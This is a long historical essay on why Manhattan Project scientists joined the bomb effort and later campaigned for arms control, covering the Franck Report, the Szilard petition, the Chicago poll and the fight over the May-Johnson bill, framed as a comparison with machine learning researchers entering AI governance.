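# How scientists' sense of responsibility for the atomic bomb drew them into arms control, and how machine learning researchers' motives compare

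## The bomb project, the people who built it, and the motives to be told apart

The first atomic bombs came out of the Manhattan Project, a secret program that the United States ran with British and Canadian partners during the Second World War. Many of the physicists and chemists who worked on it spent part of their later lives trying to limit what they had made. Some said they did so out of guilt, some said they owed the public what they knew, and some denied feeling any guilt. Since 2023 a number of machine learning researchers have similarly moved from building AI systems to AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards, treaties and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Comparing the two groups requires knowing what moved the atomic scientists, and the word "guilt" describes their motives only loosely.

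### The project in outline

German scientists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in December 1938. The following August the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb of extreme power might now be possible. Roosevelt responded with a committee, which first met on October 21, 1939, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

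Not much happened for two years. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, puts all American government spending on fission research from 1939 to 1941 at about $15 million. In 1944 the Army was spending about $2.5 million a day. British advocacy was a large part of the reason for the change. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain who especially feared a Nazi bomb, calculated that a weapon would need far less enriched uranium than physicists had supposed. Their estimate was too low, and the Germans had a better one. In 1942 Roosevelt approved an all-out effort, and the Army Corps of Engineers took it over under General Leslie Groves.

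Four of the bomb project's sites matter for what follows. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942 at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by separating the rare form that can sustain an explosion from the more common form. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium into plutonium, the other possible bomb fuel. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs under the theoretical physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They tested a plutonium bomb on July 16, 1945, in an explosion Oppenheimer had named Trinity. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on August 9. According to the National Park Service, more than 200,000 people had died as a direct result by the end of the year.

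Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses the project's own personnel report to put peak employment at 125,310. Because turnover was very high, he estimates that around half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, about one American in 250. His graph shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos. Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for roughly four fifths of both the labor and the spending.

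Almost none of those half a million people knew what they were making. James Forde, who washed test tubes in a laboratory at Columbia University, found out from a newspaper headline after the bomb had fallen. Questions about the conscience of "the people who built the bomb" therefore apply to the small minority who knew the purpose while they worked, mostly senior scientists and the younger ones around them.

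### Why the scientists joined

Above all, the scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist at Chicago and Hanford, recalled a constant terror that spread from the project's leaders, who had studied with the German physicists and knew how good they were. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* collects testimony from her and several colleagues, and the fear is strongest among the refugees.

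Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, left the fullest account of how a scientist who hated the idea of an atomic bomb could agree to build one. He reasoned that German scientists might make the bomb, that Hitler would not hesitate to use it, and that only the threat of retaliation in kind could stop him. He concluded that the Allies needed their own bomb so that nobody would ever use one, even against Germany.

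The fear was reasonable but wrong. In early 1942, German Army Ordnance had judged a bomb feasible but too slow, costly and risky for a war that Germany expected to win soon, though the Allied scientists had no way of knowing this.

Other reasons were more ordinary. Robert Christy, who worked on the Chicago reactor, found the project more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week, and he later went to Los Alamos because he would have followed Oppenheimer almost anywhere. John Wheeler, the leading physicist at Hanford, compared the work to the first steamship and the first airplane. Scientists could also refuse. According to the mathematician John Lamperti in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012), Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos because he thought the Allies could lose the war for lack of radar, which he was developing. Rabi also disliked bombing, and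 his wife did not want to go. It is hard to say which of these reasons was decisive, and the motives of most people in this history are as hard to separate.

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) reviewed the reactions of 1939 in *Nuclear Fission* and found little ethical reflection among physicists, even though newspapers discussed atomic bombs openly that year. This was largely because a weapon seemed so remote that physicists expected the next generation to build it.

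By late 1944, project officials were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat. The original reason for the project was gone, and planning shifted toward Japan. Rotblat left Los Alamos that December, the only scientist to resign on moral grounds. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, reports his later explanations for why the others stayed: some wanted to see whether the theory was right, some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

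A scientist who joined the bomb project to oppose Hitler and stayed on for the war against Japan therefore has to account for two decisions, and the first is much easier to defend. Wellerstein notes that, for this reason, government officials sometimes found it useful to stress the continuity between the early research and the later weapons program. Scientists looking back were tempted to do the same.

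### Arms control and its need for physicists

Arms control means that states agree to limit the testing, number, type or use of weapons, and then check that the limits are kept. In 1945 many scientists wanted a more ambitious system called international control, which would have put atomic materials and plants under a world authority so that no state could build bombs in secret. Both require work by people other than diplomats.

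Physicists measure the size of an explosion, its yield, by the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. Trinity yielded about 20,000 tons, or 20 kilotons. A treaty that forbids tests above some yield is worth signing only if each side can estimate the other's yields from a distance, and whether they can is a question in physics. Detecting a test is also a question in physics. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi, as members of a government advisory committee, urged the United States to invite all nations to renounce the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody had yet built. Lamperti recounts that they added that other countries could detect a test even without an inspection system, which meant the proposal didn't rest on trust alone.

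Verification, which means checking that a state is keeping its word, depends on knowing where a bomb program is hardest to hide. Wartime spending shows that this is fuel production, which was the bottleneck and took enormous plants. Inspectors who understand an enrichment plant or a reactor can watch the step that no bomb program can skip, and they need people who have run such plants to tell them what cheating would look like.

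Governments needed these scientists for what they knew, so a physicist could attend arms control talks without feeling any remorse.

### Five motives

Guilt, in the strict sense, means blaming oneself for an act one believes was wrong at the time. Robert Wilson, who headed the experimental physics division at Los Alamos and came from a Quaker background, is a fair example. Twenty-five years after Trinity he wrote that he regretted not having left when Germany was defeated. Elsewhere he said he would have liked to stop "in terms of all I believed in", and could not understand why he had not. This was guilt rather than sadness about how things turned out, because he was judging his conduct by beliefs he already held in 1945.

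People can also feel bound to deal with the results of their work without thinking that the work was wrong. This is responsibility without blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the best reason to take it seriously, though it can sound like an evasion. In his essay "Moral Luck" he imagines a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Anyone can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret that he killed the child, a feeling Williams named "agent-regret". Sussman (2014) writes in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that it attaches to bad consequences for which we are causally but not morally responsible. Most of us would think a little less of a driver who correctly said he was not at fault and drove on.

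The comparison with the bomb is imperfect because the scientists were trying to make a bomb, while the driver was not trying to hit anyone. Agent-regret best fits someone who expected the bomb to deter and never be dropped. It is a poor fit for the scientists, including Oppenheimer, who sat on the committee that recommended cities as targets. But even one of them could believe that he had chosen rightly and was still responsible for dealing with the consequences, which is all that responsibility without blame requires.

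The duty to inform is the belief that people with rare technical knowledge of a danger owe that knowledge to the public and to officials. Dieter Gruen, a young chemist at Oak Ridge, helped to start an organization there after the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *Moral Responsibility of Scientists*, he said its message was that there were no secrets about atoms and no defense against atomic weapons. People can feel this duty whatever they think of Hiroshima, and even if they did not build the dangerous thing themselves. An engineer who notices a crack in somebody else's dam, for example, ought to speak up.

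Another motive was fear of an arms race. Oppenheimer and the two chief administrators of American wartime science, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, foresaw secret arms races with hydrogen bombs and ballistic missiles. They hoped for international control and concluded that the first use of the bomb should be especially horrific, to shock the world into accepting such control. The Franck Report, a plea from Chicago scientists in June 1945, started from much the same fear but argued against bombing a city, so we can't infer what a person thought of Hiroshima from their fear of an arms race alone.

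Finally, scientists had a professional interest in free research. Their work depends on publishing and on criticizing one another's results, and wartime secrecy stopped both. The Chicago committees that discussed postwar problems opposed continued secrecy and wanted public money for peaceful nuclear research. Even the scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries found secrecy abhorrent and thought it would corrupt science, according to Physics Today (1976). A physicist who told the public in 1945 that there was no atomic secret to keep was therefore giving a true warning while also defending a legitimate professional interest.

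### Telling the motives apart

People rarely label their own motives, and the same words can fit several. The Chicago veterans of the project who founded the journal *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* believed that they "could not remain aloof to the consequences of their work". That belief could reflect guilt, responsibility without blame, or a duty to inform. Documents from the time, later recollections, and acts that required personal sacrifice help to narrow down the motive.

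Documents from the time are valuable because the people writing them did not know how things would turn out. Nobody writing in June 1945 could be reacting to Hiroshima. But a scientist petitioning the Secretary of War picks arguments that might sway him, and private remorse is not among them, so its absence from a memorandum proves little. Some records are also false. Rotblat said that the authorities let him leave the project only on condition that he hide his real reason and cite family concerns. If so, a historian who trusted the explanation he gave in 1944 over the one he gave later would misunderstand why he left.

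People talk most freely about conscience when looking back decades later, and these recollections need the most care. For example, Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* says that Oppenheimer recited the best-known words about the bomb, a line from the Bhagavad Gita about becoming death, after the Trinity explosion. Preston (2017) traces the line to a 1965 television documentary, in which Oppenheimer recalled the words running through his head. The retelling has turned a thought he reported twenty years later into something he said at the time.

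Wilson's regret is similarly complicated. He wrote that in 1945 it never occurred to him to reconsider his part in the work, and that none of his friends raised the question when Germany fell. Yet he had organized a meeting at Los Alamos on what the bomb would do to civilization, and at such meetings Oppenheimer argued that the work should go on even after a German defeat. Both accounts can be true, since Oppenheimer apparently made this argument before the surrender. Still, Wilson seems to have later remembered less doubt than there was.

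Rotblat did not publish his reasons for leaving until 1985. In one interview he said that he saw as soon as he reached Los Alamos, around the start of 1944, that his fear of a German bomb was groundless. In another he put the decisive moment toward the end of that year. He also remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians, and Scientific American attributes his departure some nine months later to disgust at this remark. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his own papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. These discrepancies don't make him a liar, since he published the account some forty years after leaving, and knowing how events turned out tends to make people remember them as tidier than they were.

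Motives are harder to fake when acting on them takes sacrifice, and Rotblat gave up too much in leaving the bomb project to have done it for appearances. By his own account, he faced a security file that described him as a Soviet spy, had to promise to break off contact with his colleagues, and lost a crate of notes and belongings on the train out. He then did no further weapons work and turned to medical physics.

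But how much people gave up is better evidence of how strong their motive was than of which motive it was. Dread of an arms race can make someone give up a career as readily as guilt can. It helps to look also at what they chose to do. We would expect a person who thinks that building the bomb was wrong to stop building bombs. A person moved by the duty to inform might keep designing weapons while lecturing about their dangers, and see no contradiction. Someone who mainly wanted the freedom to do research should lose interest in politics once the laboratory is open and the grants have arrived.

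## Warnings from inside the project, 1944 to July 1945

Between 1944 and July 1945, several people inside the Manhattan Project tried to warn their governments about atomic weapons in letters, reports and petitions. They wrote these before Hiroshima, so guilt over the bombing cannot explain them. Some of the writers may still have felt guilty about building the bomb, and one came close to saying so, but they wrote mostly about knowing of a danger that almost nobody else knew of.

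### Bohr's approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns to heads of government in 1944. He expected the United States and the Soviet Union to race each other for atomic weapons after the war, and wanted the Western allies to talk to the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt's, was his go-between. Frankfurter gave him a message for Churchill. Bohr passed it on in a letter, writing that the President saw in the project "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" and hoped the two leaders could work out how to handle it.

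Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's idea when they met in London, as CERN Courier recounts. Roosevelt was more sympathetic, and told Bohr in August that he would raise the matter with Churchill the following month, according to johnw in *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*. Whether or not he did, the two leaders rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. They did so in a short memorandum they initialed that September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate, *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. They thought the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

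Bohr acted out of fear of an arms race rather than regret, since the atomic bomb had not yet been used on a city. He went to the people who could do something about it. He had better access than any of the scientists who tried after him, but he ended up under suspicion.

### James Franck's condition

James Franck was a German experimental physicist and Nobel laureate. In 1933 he publicly resigned his post at Göttingen in protest at the Nazi laws against Jewish officials, although as a veteran of the First World War he could have kept it. During the war, Fritz Haber, the chemist behind Germany's gas attacks, had recruited Franck and other scientists to help release chlorine toward the Allied lines when the wind was right. Franck later tested gas masks at Haber's institute, where the researchers experimented on themselves in a room full of poison gas.

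Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium work at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, asked Franck to head its chemistry division. Franck agreed on the condition that Compton let him give his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level of government once it was ready, provided no other country had built one first. *James Franck*, by Franck's grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2010), suggests that the gas work may have made Franck more alert to the ethics and politics of the bomb.

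That is a grandson's guess, and Franck did not refuse either the gas work or the bomb work. But his condition is unusually good evidence of motive, because he claimed a say over the weapon before it existed, when he had nothing to feel guilty about except having agreed to help.

### The Franck Report

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb and was led by Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Soon after Compton reported this in Chicago, Franck and six colleagues began work on a report, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted *The Franck Report*, by Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), and the group finished it on June 11.

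The Franck Report began by arguing that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. The basic physics was common knowledge, the British knew most of the rest, and Russian scientists had understood what fission implied by 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not help, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. The report said other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

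The Franck Report argued that having more bombs than the enemy would not keep anyone safe. American industry could build a larger stockpile, but a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and no other kind of warfare favored the attacker so heavily. Science had often found defenses against new weapons, but it could not promise an adequate one against the atomic bomb. The only alternative the report offered to an international agreement was to break up the big cities and scatter their people and factories across the country.

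Franck and his colleagues believed that every great power would dread atomic war enough to want a treaty, and that only mutual suspicion stood in the way. The first use of the bomb mattered so much to them because a country that had built such a weapon in secret and then dropped it without warning would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. They compared the bomb to poison gas, which Franck knew at first hand. The United States had large stocks of gas but did not use them, and polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using gas even to win the war against Japan sooner.

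They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, after which the United States could offer to renounce it if other countries did too. They did not rule out dropping it on Japan later, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

They also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless, arguing that in that case the United States should not even demonstrate the bomb. It should delay the arms race for as long as possible and use the time to build up its lead, since new ways of making bomb fuel might provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. They wrote that this argument held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations".

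The Franck Report, written by project scientists in June 1945, underestimated the weapon. It predicted that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, and the Trinity test produced about that yield five weeks later.

The Franck Report claimed no authority on national policy. But it said that events had made its signers "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware, and that they therefore felt it their duty to urge the government to face it. This is almost purely a duty to inform, because it depends on what they knew rather than on anything they had done. The report later says that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that "we cannot take the same attitude now". That is closer to responsibility without blame, because it concerns the results of their own work. They didn't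 say that the work had been wrong. They recalled their fear of Germany to answer the charge that it was strange for the bomb's inventors to hesitate over using it, and an Army censor inked out the sentence that followed.

Compton and Franck took the report to Washington, found Stimson out of town, and left it for him. Compton added a note objecting that it gave too little weight to the lives a quicker end to the war would save.

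He also sat on the panel of four scientists who advised the Interim Committee, with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley. The committee had asked them whether they could devise a demonstration likely to end the war. On June 16 they replied that they could not, and that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Howard Gest, a microbiologist who had worked in the chemistry division at Oak Ridge during the war, reproduces the passage in his memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The panel described their colleagues as divided. Those who wanted a demonstration feared that using the bomb would spoil later negotiations, while others thought that using it would improve the chances of preventing war altogether.

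The panel considered a narrower question than Franck had. Even if a demonstration had failed to make Japan surrender, it might have helped the United States negotiate with the Soviet Union, which was Franck's main reason for proposing it. It might also have achieved nothing, because Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did, as the historian David Holloway argues.

### The Szilard petition

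Leo Szilard, who was on Franck's committee, had already tried to reach the White House. Roosevelt died in April 1945 before the two could meet. The historian Andrew Rotter recounts that Truman's appointment secretary then sent Szilard to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, the next Secretary of State, who was unsympathetic.

In July Szilard turned to a petition because he wanted the moral case against using the bomb put to the President. Franck and his colleagues had found that case very convincing, according to the historian Alice Kimball Smith, whom Gest quotes, but the Franck Report had argued mostly from strategy. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), the first version, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard then softened it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of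 the United States* (1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved before deciding.

Szilard was blunter with his colleagues. In a letter that went with copies of the petition for Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (1945), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but he wanted a large number of scientists to go on record anyway. He wrote that many of them thought individual Germans shared the guilt for their country's acts because they had not protested, although a German who protested risked his life and the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. The public did not know there was a choice to make, which he said "increases our responsibility in this matter".

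Szilard did raise the subject of guilt before Hiroshima, but he was warning his colleagues about guilt they had not yet incurred and could still avoid by speaking up. Someone who acts on such a warning acts from conscience without having anything to atone for.

Sources differ on how many people signed the petition. The list printed with it, which is the best evidence for Chicago, has 70 names, including Szilard's. Compton remembered 67, and an edition of Szilard's recollections gives 68. Gest also found at least 67 signatures from Oak Ridge, including his own, on a separate petition that asked for a demonstration first, and 18 more on another dated July 13. By his count, about 152 people signed one version or another. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a physician, are on the Chicago list. Franck is not on it, though Edward Teller believed he agreed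 with Szilard, so some of the members who are not on it may have objected to the method more than to the aim.

The petition almost certainly never reached Truman. Military authorities at Oak Ridge stopped people from circulating it. Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the signed sheets through official channels, so he gave them to Compton, who passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed them to General Groves. They arrived at Stimson's office on August 1, while Truman was still in Europe for the Potsdam conference, and Stimson's assistant put them in a secret file. An Army captain explained the decision in a memorandum the following year, writing that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had their chance to comment through the panel of four.

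Meanwhile Groves was looking for ways to act against Szilard. On July 4 he wrote to Churchill's science adviser with questions about him (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, the Army classified it again, and it stayed secret until 1958. Someone drew up lists of the signers, sorting them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noting when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published these documents, thinks the lists were probably used for retaliation, which would mean that signing was riskier than Szilard had told his colleagues.

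### The Chicago poll

Compton wanted to know how widely the Chicago staff shared these views. At his suggestion the chemist Farrington Daniels, who directed the laboratory, organized a secret ballot in July. About two thirds of the academic staff in the sections he covered took part. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes on five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
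|---|---:|---:|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to make Japan surrender quickly, at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
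| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The second option was ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over empty water, or it could mean an attack on a military target or even a city, followed by a pause. The bombing of Hiroshima nearly fits the latter reading. Nichols added the first two options together and wrote that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third options and found 72 percent for a demonstration first. Gest reports both figures and prefers the 72 percent. Both sums are correct, and both include the 69 people who chose the second option.

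Only 23 of the 150 Chicago scientists polled wanted to use the bomb in whatever way the military found most effective, and only 19 chose an option that excluded military use. Most wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb.

### Teller's refusal

Szilard asked Teller, a fellow Hungarian at Los Alamos, to help with the petition there. Teller declined in early July, in a letter published as *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945). He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because what they were working on was so terrible that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He said he had worked because the problems interested him, and did not claim to have done it out of duty.

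His reasons for not signing were partly practical. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, and thought the only hope was to get rid of war. People would have to learn how deadly the next war would be, and for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He also objected on principle, because he did not think he and his colleagues were entitled to a say in how the government used the bomb just because they had happened to invent it. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and he felt entitled to work only for lifting the secrecy so that they could exercise it.

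Teller comes closer to confessing guilt than anyone else in these documents, and he concluded from it that he should do nothing about the petition. He wrote that if Szilard convinced him the work was wrong, he would quit, but he would hardly start protesting. So a scientist could have a bad conscience and still see no reason to campaign. Teller may have been justifying a decision he had reached for other reasons, since Oppenheimer had also talked him out of circulating the petition, advice Teller later said he regretted taking. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's view that the two men may never have disagreed.

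Glenn Seaborg, a member of Franck's committee, later used the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion. He recalled that "by an accident of history" he and his colleagues were among the very few who knew of the danger, and therefore "felt obligated to express" their views (quoted in Wikipedia's *Franck Report*). Teller was right that knowing how to build a bomb doesn't make someone a good judge of when to use it. But his proposal could not work in time, because the people could not take responsibility for a decision they had never heard of, and the secrecy would not lift until the military situation allowed it.

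### Rotblat, who left, and Wilson, who stayed

By then Joseph Rotblat had been gone from the project for half a year. His 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", part of which appears as *Rotblat Account*, describes how Bohr used to come to his room at Los Alamos in the morning to listen to the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw between East and West. These talks deepened the unease Rotblat had felt since Groves's remark about the Russians at dinner.

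Even so, Rotblat stayed until late 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project and "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He gave much the same account by email near the end of his life, according to a 2005 note in The New York Review of Books. Groves's remark had shocked him, but he decided to leave only when James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists, told him that an American intelligence team had found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, more than four months before the German surrender, though some retellings place his departure after it.

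Most other scientists on the project had waited to be recruited, but Rotblat had asked Chadwick in 1939 for permission to start research on a bomb. He told an interviewer in 1989 that he felt "an extra responsibility" because of this. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* describes this as guilt, but his word was responsibility. In the 1985 article he wrote that he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation. He seems to have regretted the need to join more than the decision, although he spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

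Rotblat's departure could not serve as an example, because security officers had forbidden him to explain it. Robert Wilson's recollections suggest that the ban worked well. He recalled in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that he headed the Cyclotron Group at Los Alamos in 1944, and Rotblat worked on the cyclotron for part of that year. Yet Wilson later said he did not know of anyone who had left, or even suggested leaving, when Germany fell. He may well have known that Rotblat had gone, and believed the story that Rotblat was worried about his family.

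Wilson had done more than most to raise the question. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) collects his memories, including one of "a pretty intense discussion" of why they were still making a bomb when the war was virtually won. He said he had thought they were fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". Wilson had called a meeting about the bomb's effect on civilization, but he went back to work afterwards and never found an explanation that satisfied him. The closest he came was to say that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that life at Los Alamos was directed toward one thing.

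### Why Chicago dissented more than Los Alamos

Timing is probably the main reason the warnings came mostly from Chicago. Von Hippel points out that the Metallurgical Laboratory there had largely finished its wartime work by the end of 1944, so its scientists had time to think about what came next. Los Alamos was still racing to build a working bomb. By Rotblat's account, curiosity kept most of his colleagues at Los Alamos. That curiosity would last until the test, whereas the Chicago physicists had satisfied theirs when their reactor ran in 1942.

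The two directors also treated dissent differently. Compton disagreed with Franck, but he helped deliver Franck's report, suggested the poll and forwarded Szilard's petition. Oppenheimer discouraged Teller from circulating the petition. Both men had signed the panel's advice that there was no acceptable alternative to military use, so they differed mainly over how far their staff should take part in the debate.

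The Los Alamos scientists had no comparable chance to sign, and Daniels polled only Chicago, so it is hard to say how much less they objected. According to Gest, the authorities had cut off telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. The Oak Ridge signatures are also not fully independent of Chicago's, because some of the Oak Ridge staff, including Gest, had moved from Chicago in 1943.

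The Chicago scientists also had a professional reason to speak up. Their war work was running out, and they needed to know what would become of their field. Franck and colleagues opened their report with the postwar organization of nuclear research, and asked that any system of control leave as much freedom for peaceful work as safety allowed. This professional interest helps explain why they were discussing politics before their colleagues in New Mexico, though it doesn't make their warning insincere. Some Los Alamos scientists told Rotblat that debate over using the bomb should wait until after the test, which took place three weeks before Hiroshima.

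## The campaign to inform the public, August 1945 to 1947

Within weeks of Hiroshima, scientists at Los Alamos were openly debating the bomb, and on August 30, 1945, some of them founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. They believed that "by virtue of their special knowledge" they had political and social responsibilities beyond those of other citizens. Franck and Szilard had told a few officials much the same in secret. Now that the bomb was public knowledge, scientists could speak to the public, and over the next few months they built organizations to do so. Historians call this campaign the scientists' movement.

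### The new organizations

Robert Wilson's article *Co-operation or Chaos?*, published in early 1946, described the Los Alamos association from the inside. More than five hundred people usually came to its weekly meetings, and its executive committee met every day. Specialists studied the technical questions. For example, the association relied on scientists from the radar laboratory when it said an adequate defense was unlikely. Wilson claimed that over 90 percent of the scientific staff who developed the bomb had joined one of the new groups, but he was campaigning and the figure may be too high.

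He also wrote that American scientists had never organized over money or job security, and that when they did organize it was from "a deep and profound sense of moral responsibility". The first claim isn't quite right. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) traces part of the movement to the American Association of Scientific Workers, which opened its first chapter in 1938 and was close to being a trade union. Oppenheimer was an early member.

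In 1946 Wilson expressed no regret about having stayed at Los Alamos after Germany's defeat, though he would twenty-five years later. He defended the purpose of the work, which was to free the world from the fear of aggressive nations, but he was horrified by how people might misuse the result. He may have felt more than he wrote, since an appeal to the public was no place for a confession. The motives he gave were a sense of responsibility, without blame, and a duty to inform the public.

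Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge formed their own groups at about the same time. At Chicago, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September with John Simpson, Hyman Goldsmith and others, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The first issue, a six-page newsletter, came out on December 10. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *About us*, the founders wanted to urge fellow scientists to help shape policy and to help the public understand what the bombings meant. Rabinowitch and Simpson had already argued in *Life* magazine in October that scientists, "having helped man to make this first step into this new world", had to warn and advise humanity. They based this duty on what they had done as well as on what they knew.

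Delegates from the wartime laboratories met in Washington at the end of October and set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November. Early in 1946 they opened it to scientists who had not worked on the bomb, and it became the Federation of American Scientists. The federation says its founders felt a duty, both as experts and as citizens, to educate the public about the dangers of the atomic age. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. It also joined with eleven civilian organizations to form the National Committee on Atomic Information, which sent speakers and leaflets through churches, labor unions and the League of Women Voters.

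Drueding (2004) stresses how young the campaigners were. This undergraduate thesis, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history of the movement. Of the 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office in November 1945, only six were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, who had advised the government to use the bomb, did not help run the campaign. If guilt over Hiroshima had been the campaign's main motive, we might expect these four to have been prominent in it. But they had less need of a public campaign, since officials already listened to them.

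### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

For two months after Hiroshima, the scientists' groups said little in public because the War Department had asked them to hold back. They began speaking out in October, when Senator Edwin Johnson and Representative Andrew May introduced a War Department bill on the domestic control of atomic energy.

The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. Drueding points out that the bill neither required nor barred military officers in these posts. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist visiting Chicago, reported that scientists there feared an Army man would be administrator and a Navy man his deputy. The commission would have had custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information. It would also have had full power over research on any scale that involved fission or the transmutation of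 atoms, which included a good deal of ordinary nuclear physics.

It could have kept any information secret. Drueding gives the penalty for breaking a security rule as up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, rising to thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to harm the United States. Garisto also gives ten years but puts the fine at $10,000.

Congress heard one day of testimony, from the Secretary of War, Groves, Bush and Conant, and closed the hearings. After the scientists protested, it heard Szilard and Anderson on a second day. On October 11 Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence offended many of the younger scientists by sending a telegram endorsing the bill. Anderson thought that "these worthy men were duped". Oppenheimer told Congress that "you could do almost anything under that bill", and that a wise commission would have almost complete freedom. His critics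 did not dispute this, but they doubted that the commission would be wise.

By mid-October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel, and by the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week. The scientists called on congressmen, wrote for newspapers and got supporters around the country to send letters and telegrams. Compton complained to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by giving congressmen their views. Truman withdrew his support for the bill in November, and the Senate never debated it.

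Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement bill on December 20. It gave the scientists nearly everything they wanted, including a clause that would let any later international agreement override it. In February 1946, news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing secrets, some about the bomb, to the Soviet Union. Letters supporting McMahon's bill dwindled almost overnight. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to look into all of the commission's business, and the Chicago chemist Thorfin Hogness, with help from General Eisenhower, persuaded him to limit the board to military matters. The House passed the bill with 71 amendments, and a joint committee removed some of them before Truman signed the bill on August 1.

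| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Part-time commission; administrator and deputy may be officers | Full-time civilian commission | Civilian commission, with a military liaison committee |
| Technical information | Commission may keep anything secret | Open unless the commission restricts it | Secret until the commission releases it |
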